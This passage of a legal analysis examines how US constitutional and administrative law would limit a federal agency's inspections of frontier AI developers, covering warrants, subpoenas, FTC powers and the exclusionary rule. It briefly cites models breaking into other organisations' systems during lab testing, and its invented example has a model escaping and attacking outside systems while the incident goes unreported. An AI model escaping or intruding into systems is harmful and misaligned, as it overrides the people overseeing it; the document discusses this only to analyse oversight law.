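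Even after Congress passes a law, courts may reject an agency's reading of it. For forty years, courts generally had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though an agency's reasoning may persuade them. In that case, the federal fisheries agency had made herring boats pay for the onboard observers who monitored their fishing, and the boats' owners argued that the statute did not allow this. An AI agency that charged developers for its evaluators without clear authority would invite the same challenge.

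Congress can still leave details to an agency, for example by letting it set "appropriate" conditions of access, but a court decides how far that permission extends. The EU's implementing regulation might be read to allow employee-level access to the whole company. A US agency would have a weak case for claiming the same access under a statute that mentioned only access to a model.

Agencies have more freedom in choosing their methods. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspected two power plants at Dow's 2,000-acre chemical works in Michigan with the company's consent. When Dow refused a second visit, the EPA hired a commercial photographer to fly over the site with a mapping camera, rather than seek a warrant. Dow objected that the Clean Air Act let the agency enter premises but did not mention aerial photography.

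In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that objection. An agency with a general power to investigate may normally use standard investigative methods, and Congress does not have to list them all. The Court also held, by five votes to four, that taking the photographs from public airspace was not a search under the Fourth Amendment.

An agency with a general power to investigate AI companies could therefore probably test a public chatbot as any customer could. But the Court stressed that the EPA had used a method open to the public, and said that entering an enclosed area would raise "significantly different questions", as would using a device to pick up confidential conversations through walls. Employee accounts and stored logs are more like the inside of Dow's buildings than the view from the air.

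### Administrative warrants

The Supreme Court began requiring warrants for inspections in 1967, as the Tenth Circuit recounts in *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), a case about dog kennels. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court sided with a San Francisco tenant who had repeatedly refused to let housing inspectors in without a warrant. It reasoned that, without a warrant, an occupant cannot tell whether the inspection is necessary, what its limits are or whether the inspector has any authority. In *See v. City of Seattle*, decided the same day, the Court applied the rule to commercial premises after a warehouse owner had refused a fire inspection.

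However, the Court made these warrants fairly easy to get. For a criminal search warrant, officers must show probable cause that they will find evidence of a crime. For an administrative warrant, which authorizes a regulatory inspection, the agency only has to show that it followed reasonable standards in choosing whom to inspect, such as the time since the last inspection or the type of building. It does not have to suspect the particular occupant. An AI agency could ask for a warrant to inspect every frontier developer once a year, or after each release of a model above a computing threshold.

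In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces federal workplace-safety law, argued that it should not need warrants because employers would hide hazards while an inspector went to court. The Supreme Court replied that a judge can issue a warrant *ex parte*, without notifying the company, so inspectors can still arrive by surprise. It also expected most businesses to let inspectors in voluntarily. The Court reasoned that without warrants, field staff would have almost unlimited discretion over whom to search and when.

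Administrative warrants are not meant for criminal investigations. In May 2025 the government asked a federal court in Texas for one so that immigration agents could search locked rooms at a business, seize people without lawful status and find out whether the business made a practice of employing such people. Magistrate Judge Andrew Edison refused, according to Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog. An appeals court had approved a similar warrant in 1981, but in 1986 Congress introduced civil and criminal penalties for employers who knowingly hire unauthorised workers. Edison therefore considered the search "inherently criminal". The application was also too broad, since it covered anyone anywhere on the premises. In addition, an administrative warrant does not allow officials to seize people.

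The ruling does not bind other courts, and many regulatory laws carry some criminal penalties. But if an AI law made it a crime to conceal a safety incident, a developer could cite the Edison ruling to argue that inspectors looking for a concealed incident needed a criminal warrant. It could also cite the ruling to oppose a warrant to search all its systems for anything unsafe.

### Inspections without a warrant

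Officials can inspect a closely regulated industry without a warrant if the authorizing statute sets adequate limits. The Supreme Court first made this exception for liquor dealers in 1970 and extended it to gun dealers in 1972, reasoning that people who enter such a business know that officials will inspect it.

*Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) extended the exception to mines. A quarry company had turned away a federal inspector who had no warrant. The Court upheld the inspection programme because the mine-safety statute limited inspectors much as a warrant would. The statute required at least four inspections a year for underground mines and two for surface mines, and operators could read the standards beforehand. The company objected that quarries had come under federal regulation only in 1966. The Court answered that history was only one factor, because if it were decisive, the government could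 never inspect a new and dangerous industry, such as nuclear power, without a warrant.

In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police had inspected a car junkyard and found stolen vehicles and parts. The Court held that officials may inspect a closely regulated business without a warrant on three conditions:

- the government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry
- the regulation needs warrantless inspections to work
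- the statute makes inspections regular and predictable enough to replace a warrant.

To meet the last condition, a statute must tell owners what inspectors may examine and must limit the inspectors' discretion. The New York law did so by restricting inspections to business hours and to the junkyard's records, vehicles and parts.

Stanford Law School's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) describes the exception as arguably tautological. The government may intrude on a business's privacy because its own heavy regulation has already left the business with little privacy.

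In *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a city rule that hotels must show their guest records to any police officer on demand. A hotel operator who refused could face six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court had recognised only four closely regulated industries, and it found that running a hotel did not inherently pose a comparable risk to the public. Hotels had to hold licences and meet hygiene standards, but so did many other businesses. Even if hotels had been closely regulated, the rule would have failed because it left officers free to choose which hotels to search and how often.

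Little wrote on SCOTUSblog that the decision appears to confine the exception to intrinsically dangerous industries. Appeals courts disagree. According to the Tenth Circuit, three treat danger as one factor among several, while another seems to require it.

The kennel case shows how much evidence the government may need to justify inspections without a warrant. Scott Johnson boards and trains bird dogs at home in Kansas. State inspectors could arrive unannounced and charge him $200 if nobody let them in within 30 minutes. The Tenth Circuit considered the industry's history of warrantless inspections, how extensive and intrusive the regulation was, whether other jurisdictions had similar schemes, and how dangerous the business was. It looked at boarding and training kennels separately from breeders and pet shops, and found that only nine states allowed surprise inspections of such kennels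 without a warrant. It then sent the case back to the trial court.

In June 2025 the trial court ruled for Johnson, as the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Johnson v. Smith* (2025) reports. Kansas had been able to seek administrative warrants since 2012 but had never used one for a routine inspection, so it could not show that warrants would not work. The court also barred the state from making kennel owners give up their Fourth Amendment rights as a condition of their licence. A law that treated AI developers as consenting to every inspection when they accepted a licence would face the same objection.

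### Could frontier AI count as closely regulated?

No court has decided this question. The government's best argument, based on the nuclear-power example in *Dewey*, is that frontier AI's short history should matter little if the danger is great enough. The government could point to the models that broke into other organisations' systems during testing by OpenAI and Anthropic. It could add that frontier developers are few and well advised, and would understand the obligations they were taking on if Congress regulated them.

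The list of closely regulated industries may also grow. In *Killgore v. City of South El Monte* (2021), the Ninth Circuit praised a trial court's "well-reasoned" order that had treated California's massage businesses as closely regulated despite *Patel*. Frontier AI seems at least as dangerous as massage, so a court might add it to the list.

A developer would answer that danger alone does not justify inspection without a warrant. Mine operators in *Dewey* had to follow detailed safety standards and knew what inspectors would check, whereas frontier developers in the United States have few such standards. California requires them to report critical safety incidents, and Illinois will require private audits from 2028, but neither requirement resembles the regular government inspection of mines.

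Congress could not fill this gap merely by passing an inspection clause. As the Tenth Circuit reads *Patel*, a court disregards the challenged inspection power when it decides whether an industry is closely regulated, because otherwise every inspection law would justify itself. The government also could not easily rely on the regulatory history of related products, such as medical devices that use AI, because courts may not define the industry too broadly.

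Under current law, the developer would probably win. The government would have a stronger case if Congress created a full licensing system with detailed safety standards. Mark and Scher treat the systems for aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors as possible models.

Even then, the government would have to show that it needed to inspect without warrants. It could argue that it needs surprise because a developer can delete a log in seconds, whereas a mine owner cannot repair a tunnel so quickly, but an *ex parte* warrant also preserves surprise. The Tenth Circuit expects evidence from practice that warrants are inadequate, and a new agency would not have any. The argument for surprise is weaker still for model evaluations, because they can take weeks and the developer usually has to help set up any internal access officials need.

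### Subpoenas and the chance to object

In *Patel*, the Supreme Court said police could use an administrative subpoena instead of a warrant to see hotel records. An administrative subpoena is an agency's demand for records or testimony. The agency does not have to show probable cause, but the recipient must be able to take its objections to a neutral decision-maker, such as a judge, before it has to comply or face a penalty. If the recipient does not object, nobody has to review the demand.

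A Texas statute seemed to deny companies this chance. In March 2024 the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced an investigation into defects in Boeing 737 aircraft and demanded records from Spirit AeroSystems, which makes their fuselages. The statute required managers to let the attorney general inspect company records "immediately". If they refused, the company could lose its right to do business in Texas, and the responsible manager could go to jail for up to 180 days. A federal trial court held the statute unconstitutional and barred Paxton from enforcing his demands against Spirit.

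During Paxton's appeal, the Texas Supreme Court (2025) reversed, in another case, a trial court judgment that had struck down the same statute for providing no review before compliance. It held that the word "immediately" leaves a company time to ask a court for protection before complying. In *Spirit Aerosystems v. Paxton* (2025), the Fifth Circuit therefore lifted the ban, leaving Texas its power to demand records, although it said that the federal trial court had ruled correctly at the time.

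Paxton had also argued that a company could get a hearing by refusing the demand and then defending itself against the penalties. The Fifth Circuit disagreed, reasoning that a company must be able to find out whether a demand is lawful while it can still comply without punishment. Developers in the EU may not have this protection if they cannot challenge the AI Office's "simple" information requests.

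Once a challenge reaches a judge, the agency usually wins. The courts used to be stricter. In 1924 the Supreme Court refused to let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, go through tobacco companies' papers at will, and condemned "fishing expeditions". But in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Court upheld an FTC order that required salt producers to report how they were complying with an earlier judgment, although the agency had not accused them of a new violation. An agency may investigate simply to assure itself that companies are obeying the law. Its demand is valid if:

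- the inquiry is within the agency's authority
- the demand is not too indefinite
- the information is reasonably relevant to the inquiry.

If the agency had authority over AI safety, a court would readily uphold a demand for the past year's incident reports and test results for named models. A demand for everything a developer has ever written about safety might be too indefinite. If an agency subpoenaed model weights, the developer could object to the burden and the risk of theft, but a court might order strict security instead of rejecting the demand.

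An agency could also question the cloud company whose chips a developer rents. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, distinguishes usage data from the content customers store. The government could probably require cloud companies to report how much computing power a customer used and for how long. Demanding training data that the customer had encrypted might be an unconstitutional search, because the customer had taken steps to keep even the cloud company from seeing it. The government cannot avoid the Fourth Amendment by making the cloud company conduct the search.

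### The Federal Trade Commission's powers

The FTC can already demand information from frontier developers. Under section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, it can order companies to answer questions or file special reports even if it does not suspect a violation. In January 2024 it used this power to ask OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet about AI investments and partnerships. In September 2025 it questioned seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about chatbots that act as companions.

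If the FTC suspects unfair or deceptive practices, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena and can require documents, written answers and testimony. OpenAI received one in 2023, according to press reports. A company can ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow the demand. If the FTC declines and the company still refuses to comply, the agency must ask a federal court to enforce it.

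The laws the FTC enforces limit these powers, and none of them deals specifically with frontier AI safety. If a developer told customers that it tested every model for dangerous capabilities, the FTC could demand the test records to check whether this was true. It would find it harder to justify questions about an unreleased model that the developer had never mentioned in public. The FTC's demands also produce mainly documents and answers. They do not let its staff enter an office, and it is doubtful whether they could force a developer to let staff run tests inside its systems.

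### Companies cannot plead self-incrimination

The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case. In *Hale v. Henkel*, the Supreme Court held that corporations do not have this protection, although they have rights under the Fourth Amendment. The Court reasoned that because the state creates corporations, it may investigate whether they have abused the privileges it gave them.

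In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the person who keeps a company's records must hand them over even if the records incriminate that person. But prosecutors may not use the act of handing them over as evidence against that person. Employees can still refuse to testify about their own conduct if the answers might incriminate them, but the company must then find someone else who can answer on its behalf.

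Companies therefore have less protection than in the EU, where *Orkem* prevents the Commission from forcing them to admit an infringement. A US agency with authority over incident reporting could ask a developer when it realised that an incident was serious enough to report, and the developer could not refuse to answer on the ground that doing so would prove a violation.

### The invented example in the United States

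If Congress had passed the law in the invented example, the agency could cite *Dow Chemical* to defend the employee accounts as a way to evaluate the released model. But the logs of an unreleased model are a different subject, and after *Loper Bright* the agency could not bring them within the law by defining "evaluation" broadly in its own rules.

Reading the logs was probably also a search. In *Patel*, the appeals court reasoned that the guest records were the hotels' private property and that hotels could exclude others from them. The same is true of a developer's internal logs. If the agency had a warrant to evaluate the released model, its staff exceeded the warrant by looking through another model's files. If it had no warrant, it would have to show that the developer had consented. Supplying the accounts would be weak evidence of consent if the developer faced a fine for refusing and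 had no chance to object.

A subpoena would have been safer. If the agency was responsible for enforcing the reporting duty, *Morton Salt* would have allowed it to demand reports of all serious incidents without suspecting that the developer had hidden one. Whether the fine stands depends on the separate rules about remedies for an unlawful inspection.

### Clauses an inspection statute would need

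Congress could write an effective inspection law without relying on the exception for closely regulated industries. The safest version would let officials subpoena records and use administrative warrants for compulsory entry and internal access.

| Clause | Reason |
|---|---|
| List the powers to test models, demand records and enter premises, and state whether they cover employee accounts, stored logs and unreleased models | Courts decide for themselves what a statute permits (*Loper Bright*) |
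| Expressly let the agency set technical details and charge for evaluations, within stated limits | The agency cannot rely on courts to accept its own reading (*Loper Bright*) |
| Require each demand to state its subject and the records or systems it covers | A demand must be relevant and not too indefinite (*Morton Salt*) |
| Let the developer object to a judge or another neutral decision-maker before any penalty starts | A company must not have to risk punishment to get a hearing (*Patel*, *Spirit*) |
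| Set neutral criteria for choosing whom to inspect, such as a yearly schedule, a new release or a reported incident | A judge can issue a warrant without suspicion of a violation (*Camara*, *Barlow's*) |
| Allow *ex parte* warrants and orders to preserve logs | Officials keep the advantage of surprise (*Barlow's*) |
| Require a criminal warrant for a search whose purpose is to find evidence of a crime | A judge may refuse an administrative warrant for it (the 2025 immigration ruling) |

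The right to object need not delay an inspection for long. The statute could give developers a few days to object and require courts to rule quickly. It could also let officials act without a warrant in an emergency, which the Supreme Court did not rule out in *Camara*. Officials would have a strong case for doing so if an AI agent were still attacking outside systems, but not if the incident had ended months ago.

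If Congress still wanted routine inspections without warrants, it would have to satisfy *Burger* as well. The law should apply only to frontier developers, state the danger they pose, and set detailed safety standards for them. It should also specify how often and at what hours officials may inspect, and which records they may examine. Congress would need evidence that warrants had failed or would fail, so it would be wise to try them first. The law should also preserve the warrant procedure in case a court strikes down warrantless inspections, so that the agency would not lose all access.

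The statute also has to state what officials may do if a developer refuses to let them in. In the liquor case of 1970, federal agents broke the lock on a storeroom after the owner refused to open it. The Supreme Court accepted that Congress could authorise inspections without a warrant, but ruled against the agents because the statute only fined owners for refusing entry and did not authorise force. The mine-safety law avoids this problem by requiring officials to seek a court order against the operator. For a frontier developer, this procedure would let a judge protect weights and trade secrets before officials gain access.

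## What United States courts do with findings from an unlawful inspection

Under the exclusionary rule, US judges usually keep evidence out of a criminal trial if officials seized it in breach of the Fourth Amendment. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the rule also protects a company that an agency wants to fine after a regulatory inspection. Federal appeals courts, each of which sets the law for one region (a circuit), have considered the question mainly in workplace-safety cases, and they disagree.

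### Deterrence against lost evidence

The Supreme Court treats the exclusion of unlawfully obtained evidence as a deterrent, since exclusion cannot restore privacy already lost. Judges therefore ask whether excluding the evidence would discourage enough unlawful searches to justify losing reliable proof.

The Supreme Court applied this test to a civil case in *United States v. Janis* (1976). Los Angeles police had seized a suspected bookmaker's records under a defective warrant and alerted the federal tax service. Tax officials used five days of records to estimate the bets Janis took over the 77 days of the police investigation, and taxed him on the total. The Court let them use the records by five votes to three. It reasoned that the police had already lost the evidence for any criminal trial and that a federal tax case was outside their "zone of primary interest". The Court admitted that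 nobody had reliable data on whether excluding evidence deters officials. It reasoned that if exclusion does deter them, excluding evidence from criminal trials deters them enough, and if it does not, there is no reason to extend it to cases like this one.

*Janis* left open whether an agency that broke the law could itself use the resulting evidence. In *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Lopez-Mendoza* (1984), the Supreme Court faced that question and again refused, by five votes to four, to exclude the evidence. It held that the immigration service could deport a man who, after an allegedly unlawful arrest at a potato-processing plant, admitted entering the country illegally. The Court reasoned that losing an occasional case would hardly change how agents behaved, because each agent arrested almost 500 people a year and more than 97% of those people left the country without a formal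 hearing. It also noted that the service trained its agents in Fourth Amendment law and disciplined those who broke it.

The majority was also unwilling to make courts ignore an ongoing violation. It thought nobody would stop an agency from ordering the clean-up of a leaking hazardous waste dump, even if the agency had obtained its evidence improperly. But four of the five justices in the majority added that they were not ruling on "egregious" violations by the government, and that their view might change if unlawful arrests proved widespread.

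In *Pennsylvania Board of Probation and Parole v. Scott* (1998), parole officers searched a parolee's home and found guns, which he was not allowed to own. Five justices let the parole board use the guns as grounds for sending him back to prison. They noted that the Court had repeatedly declined to extend the exclusionary rule beyond criminal trials, and thought disputes about searches would burden a process meant to be quick and flexible.

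A frontier developer could argue that exclusion would deter an AI agency far more than it would have deterred immigration agents. The agency would inspect only a few companies, all with lawyers ready to contest a fine, and the agency imposing the fine would employ the staff who gathered the evidence. The developer could also cite a 1965 ruling that barred unlawfully seized evidence from a proceeding to forfeit a car, because the forfeiture was a penalty for a crime. But a fine for failing to report an incident may be purely civil, and after *Scott* the developer would be asking the Supreme Court to reverse a clear trend.

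### Narrow complaints and searches of whole workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issues citations that require employers to correct hazards and often to pay a penalty. An employer can contest a citation before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, a tribunal independent of OSHA, and then before a federal appeals court.

The strictest ruling against OSHA began with a complaint about cement trucks. Sarasota Concrete dismissed Samual Storey in March 1978, and six days later he told OSHA that the company's trucks had worn tyres and erratic brakes. The company turned an inspector away. More than six months later, OSHA obtained a warrant to inspect the entire site based on this complaint alone. It found twelve minor violations, none of them involving the trucks.

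In *Raymond J. Donovan v. Sarasota Concrete Company* (1982), the Eleventh Circuit upheld the Commission's decision to exclude the evidence. A complaint about one part of a workplace justified searching that part and anything reasonably related to it. The court agreed with the Commission that excluding evidence would influence OSHA's conduct, because the Secretary of Labor supervises OSHA's inspectors, decides which citations to pursue and can quickly issue new instructions after a ruling. This reasoning would apply well to an AI agency with a small central inspection team.

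A week earlier, the Seventh Circuit had reached the opposite result in a case involving Federal Clearing Die Casting, where a hydraulic punch press severed a worker's hands in January 1980. OSHA read about the accident in a newspaper and obtained a warrant. The company refused to let inspectors in, so OSHA waited for a district court to order the inspection. More than a year after the inspection, the Seventh Circuit found that the warrant had lacked probable cause.

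In *Raymond J. Donovan v. Federal Clearing Die Casting Company* (1982), the Seventh Circuit let OSHA use evidence from an unlawful inspection. The agency had acted in good faith and with a judge's approval, and the court saw no point in deterring reasonable mistakes. Exclusion would also have prevented an order to correct any hazards, and OSHA might no longer have had grounds for a new warrant. Judge Pell dissented, arguing that exclusion could deter an agency more effectively than it deters police officers, because OSHA staff have a direct interest in whether enforcement succeeds, while an officer's work on a case may largely end with the search.

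The cases differ partly in how OSHA behaved. In *Federal Clearing*, it waited for a district judge to enforce the warrant. In *Sarasota*, it knew that courts disagreed about searches based on a narrow complaint and went ahead without checking the complaint. The Eleventh Circuit did not accept this as good faith. It also held that the Commission did not have to recognize a good-faith exception.

### Punishing a past violation or correcting a present danger

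An OSHA officer suspected that workers at a foundry in Marshall, Texas, were breathing too much silica dust and copper fumes. The company agreed to testing but refused entry the next morning, so OSHA obtained an *ex parte* warrant. When the dispute first reached the Fifth Circuit, in *Smith Steel Casting Company v. J Donovan*, the court confirmed that OSHA's regulations at the time did not authorise such warrants.

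Two years later, in *Smith Steel Casting Company v. William E. Brock* (1986), the Fifth Circuit relied on the waste dump example in *Lopez-Mendoza* to hold that OSHA may use unlawfully obtained evidence to have a hazard corrected. But OSHA may not use that evidence to penalise an employer for past violations unless the agency acted in good faith. The court found good faith here because, when OSHA applied for its warrant, four courts had upheld such warrants and only two had rejected them.

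On the same day, the Fifth Circuit applied the distinction in *Davis Metal Stamping, Inc. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1986). All the evidence was admissible for correcting hazards, so only a penalty of $2,235 was in dispute. The court upheld the penalty, again because OSHA had acted in good faith. It agreed that OSHA could rely on its own reading of its regulations, since no federal court had rejected that reading before the search.

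The Sixth Circuit later adopted the same distinction. In 1988 an employee at Trinity Industries, which made tanks in Ohio, complained of badly wired grinders, unsecured gas cylinders and oily floors. OSHA obtained a warrant to check these complaints and to inspect the whole plant if its injury rate reached the national average for manufacturing. The rate was more than three times that average, so OSHA inspected the whole plant and proposed penalties of almost $33,000.

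In *Trinity Industries, Inc. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1994), the Sixth Circuit held that a single complaint could not trigger a search of the whole plant, however neutral OSHA's other criteria were. OSHA should have investigated the complaint and read the injury records first, then sought a second warrant if it found grounds for one. It could keep the evidence because three courts had allowed the inspection. Judge Batchelder warned in a concurrence that OSHA could not claim good faith the next time, because it now knew that the policy was unlawful.

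The distinction is attractive in practice because a company must still make its workplace safe even if an inspector blundered, while the agency has a reason to respect the limits of its warrant if it wants to impose penalties. But it has had little effect on outcomes. In *Smith Steel*, *Davis* and *Trinity*, the courts found good faith and let OSHA use the evidence for penalties too, so none of the three cases shows what happens to a company that loses on correction but wins on the penalty.

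*Sarasota* is also hard to reconcile with the distinction between correcting a hazard and punishing it. OSHA had not proposed a penalty for any of the twelve violations, so the Fifth Circuit would probably have admitted all the evidence. Although the company had corrected the violations, the Eleventh Circuit treated the dispute as live, partly because no binding order required the corrections and partly because OSHA said it could seek higher penalties if the company repeated the violations. Correction and punishment are therefore not entirely separate, since an order to correct a hazard can increase a later fine.

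Excluding unlawfully obtained findings only from penalty decisions may not deter an agency that cares mainly about corrections. If OSHA could search a whole factory unlawfully and still obtain every safety order it wanted, it would lose only the fines, which in these cases were small. AI fines could be much larger, but an agency that feared a dangerous model might give up a fine to get the model shut down.

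### Challenging a warrant before the search

A company can avoid a dispute over excluding the findings by challenging an inspection in court before officials come in. Mar-Jac Poultry, which employed 1,112 people at a processing plant in Georgia, did so after a worker was burned while repairing an electrical panel in February 2016. The company let OSHA examine the accident site and the tools involved and gave it three years of injury records, but refused to open the rest of the plant.

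OSHA persuaded a magistrate to issue a warrant for a much wider inspection, arguing that the records suggested other kinds of violation, including chemical, biological and slipping hazards. The company asked the court to quash (cancel) the warrant. After hearing evidence, the same magistrate recommended quashing it, and the district judge agreed.

In *USA v. Mar-Jac Poultry, Inc* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit upheld that decision. It held that twelve eye injuries in three years, or seven slips and falls in one year, did not give reasonable grounds to suspect violations at a plant of that size. An injury may show that a hazard exists, but a hazard can exist without the employer breaking a safety rule. OSHA could still have applied for a narrower warrant covering record-keeping and the hazards connected with the accident, but it chose to appeal instead. The opinion is unpublished, so it does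 not bind later courts.

An AI agency would face the same objection if it treated one escaped agent as a reason to search all of a developer's models. It would need a connection between that agent and the other models, such as shared safeguards or a pattern of similar failures. A list of minor incidents might not be enough, especially if the law allows some failures during testing. The developer could use this procedure only if it saw the warrant before the inspection began. It could not have done so in the invented example if the warrant was properly limited and staff departed from it only after they had logged in.

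### When officials break a statute or their own rules

An inspection can be unlawful without breaching the Constitution. Inspectors might fail to give the ten days' notice that a statute requires, or open employees' email when their agency's manual forbids it. Courts exclude evidence less often for these breaches than for constitutional ones.

The leading case is *United States v. Caceres* (1979). A tax agent secretly recorded a taxpayer offering a bribe, but had not obtained the advance Justice Department approval that the tax service's manual required. The Supreme Court let prosecutors use the recordings because neither the Constitution nor any statute required that approval. It feared that if courts excluded evidence after every breach of an internal rule, agencies would write fewer rules to protect the public.

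The Supreme Court said in *Sanchez-Llamas v. Oregon* (2006) that it had excluded evidence because of a statutory violation mainly where the statute protected important Fourth or Fifth Amendment interests. A limit on which computer files officials may open would probably protect such interests, but a deadline for filing an inspection report would not.

A court that followed *Caceres* closely might not exclude evidence at all for a breach of an agency's regulations. The warrant in *Smith Steel* was invalid only because OSHA's regulations did not provide for it, but the Fifth Circuit assumed that the exclusionary rule applied and went straight to the question of good faith. It acknowledged in *Davis* that the defect was not a breach of the Fourth Amendment. The Tenth Circuit, in *Robberson Steel Co. v. Occupational Safety & Health Review Commission*, cited *Caceres* when it applied a good-faith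 exception to OSHA cases.

The company may also be able to have the agency's decision set aside. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on federal agencies, a court must set aside a decision that exceeds an agency's statutory authority or ignores a procedure the law requires. The Supreme Court noted in *Caceres* that the case involved a criminal trial, not a challenge to an agency's decision under that Act. If an AI statute required a hearing before any fine and the agency held none, a court could annul the fine without excluding any evidence.

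This remedy is less certain when the agency followed the right procedure for the fine but broke a rule while gathering the evidence. The court must consider whether the error caused harm. A developer would have a good case if the agency had no other proof, but a poor one if the same facts appeared in reports the developer had filed. Even if the developer wins, the agency can usually correct its mistake and start again.

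### Evidence in plain view

Officials carrying out a lawful search can use evidence in plain view if they are entitled to be where they are and can see at once that it points to a violation. In *Horton v. California* (1990), the Supreme Court held that they can do so even if they did not find the evidence by accident. This rule is more generous to officials than the EU's *Deutsche Bahn* judgment, in which the court ruled against the Commission for briefing its inspectors on a separate suspicion.

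But officials may not search further to turn a suspicion into proof. In *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), a police officer who was lawfully in an apartment moved stereo equipment to read its serial numbers. The Court treated that small movement as a separate search, for which the officer lacked probable cause. If an evaluation tool displayed the alert "unreported escape" beside the released model's results, the agency could probably use the alert. Clicking the alert to open another model's logs would be more like moving the stereo.

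The plain-view doctrine is hard to limit in computer searches, because officials often have to look through many files to find the ones they want. Federal agents investigating steroids in baseball had a warrant for the drug-test records of ten players but copied a directory with results for hundreds of others. In *United States v. Comprehensive Drug Testing* (2010), the Ninth Circuit upheld orders to return the other players' results and refused to let the government treat everything in the directory as in plain view. That reasoning would help a developer whose employee accounts give access to far more than the model under evaluation.

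### Evidence found through the unlawful search

Exclusion normally extends to derivative evidence, a rule the Supreme Court established in *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* (1920). Federal officials had emptied the company's offices without a warrant while its owners were under arrest. After a court made the officials return the papers, prosecutors demanded the originals by subpoena. The Supreme Court ruled that the company did not have to hand them over, because the government had learned what to ask for through the unlawful search.

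The government can still use the same facts if it has an independent source for them. In *Murray v. United States* (1988), agents entered a warehouse unlawfully, saw bales of marijuana and later obtained a warrant without mentioning what they had seen. The Supreme Court held that the drugs were admissible as evidence if the agents would have applied for the warrant anyway and the unlawful entry had not influenced the magistrate. Evidence is also admissible if officials would inevitably have found it by lawful means, or if its connection to the unlawful search is remote enough.

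Whether a court excludes findings also depends on who did the search. In *Janis*, the Supreme Court noted that the exclusionary rule does not apply when a private party or a foreign government conducts the unlawful search. A US agency could therefore probably use logs that an employee had leaked unprompted, or that the EU's AI Office had copied unlawfully without American involvement. If California officials searched a developer unlawfully, a federal agency that took no part could cite *Janis* to use their findings in a civil case. An agency could not avoid the rule by asking someone else to do the search, which also matters for private auditors working under a statute.

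### Whether the fine in the example would survive

If the agency in the invented example had a warrant for its evaluation, a developer in the Fifth or Sixth Circuit could ask the court to exclude the unreleased model's logs because the fine punishes a past violation. In the Eleventh Circuit, the developer could rely on *Sarasota*, where the evidence was also unrelated to the reason for the search.

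However, many frontier developers have their headquarters in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit. That court suggested in 1978 that the exclusionary rule should not apply to OSHA proceedings at all, though the inspection in that case predated the warrant requirement. A developer there would have to persuade the court to follow the other circuits.

If the rule applies, the agency's main defence would be good faith. That defence usually protects officials who follow a warrant that later proves defective, but in the example the warrant was sound and the staff went beyond it. In *United States v. Leon* (1984), the main case on good faith, the Supreme Court assumed that officers had searched only where they could reasonably believe the warrant allowed. In *Illinois v. Krull* (1987), it also protected an officer who had inspected a car wrecking yard under a statute that a court later struck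 down, but it declined to extend that protection to officials who misjudge what a valid statute permits.

The agency might have a stronger case if its published rules had said that an evaluation covers all stored logs, and no court had yet disagreed. It could then cite *Davis*, where OSHA was entitled to rely on its reading of its regulations. The developer would reply that the agency had gambled with the developer's rights, as in *Sarasota*, and that since *Loper Bright* an agency has had less reason to trust its own reading of a statute. A court might excuse the first inspection of this kind, but the agency could not use the same excuse once a court had ruled such inspections unlawful.

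If the court excluded the logs, a new demand for the incident file would face an objection under *Silverthorne*. The agency would answer that *Morton Salt* allows it to demand incident reports without any suspicion, so it did not need the logs. But under *Murray*, the agency would have to show that it would have sent the demand without the logs, not just that it could have. An annual questionnaire to every developer, scheduled before the evaluation, would be convincing evidence of that. A demand naming the unreleased model and the date of the incident, sent the week after staff read the logs, would be very hard to defend.

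The developer is therefore in a weaker position than a criminal defendant, but probably in a stronger one than it would be under the EU's *Dow Benelux* rule on chance finds. If the agency has no independent evidence and the court accepts that the exclusionary rule applies to fines, this fine should fail.

### Whether it could order the developer to make the model safe

Suppose that, instead of imposing a fine, the agency orders the developer to stop using the unreleased model until it has fixed the flaw that let the model escape. Under *Smith Steel* and *Trinity*, the court would treat the model like the leaking waste dump and admit the logs, even if staff had plainly exceeded the warrant. The agency would not need to prove good faith.

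The agency would still have to show that there is a danger to correct, because the logs describe a past incident. If the developer has since deleted the model or repaired its safeguards, an order based on the logs might look like punishment rather than correction. The agency's case would be stronger if the logs showed that staff were still running the model with the same permissions. It could then also use the logs to prove how the model escaped and which safeguard failed.

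Even when a court admits an agency's evidence, it may not be enough to support the remedy the agency wants. In *Smith Steel*, OSHA wanted the foundry to install a new sand-handling system, at a cost of about $145,000 or $281,000 depending on the design. The Fifth Circuit sent that part of the case back because OSHA had not shown that the company could afford either design. The court relied on a requirement of workplace-safety law, and an AI statute might set a different test. But a developer could similarly argue that closer monitoring would remove the danger at far lower cost than a shutdown.

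Admitting the logs would also not give the agency a power that Congress had withheld. If the law in the example allows safety orders only for released models, the court would set aside an order about an unreleased model, however dangerous the logs showed it to be. Congress would have to extend the power to internal models before the agency could issue such an order.

In the Eleventh Circuit, the developer could object that *Sarasota* excluded evidence even though no penalty was at stake. The agency would answer that the violations in that case were minor and already corrected, and that the Supreme Court decided *Lopez-Mendoza* two years later. The agency would probably win if the model could still attack outside systems. Its case would be weaker if staff had deliberately ignored the warrant or lied to get the accounts, because the justices in *Lopez-Mendoza* left open the possibility of excluding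 evidence after an egregious violation.

If the reporting duty continues until the developer complies, the agency could argue that ordering it to file the missing report now corrects an ongoing violation. The *Smith Steel* distinction would let the agency use the logs to support that order, but not to seek a fine for the earlier failure to report. If the developer ignored the order, the agency could seek a penalty for that refusal without needing the logs to prove it.

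## Testing by agreement in the United States and the United Kingdom

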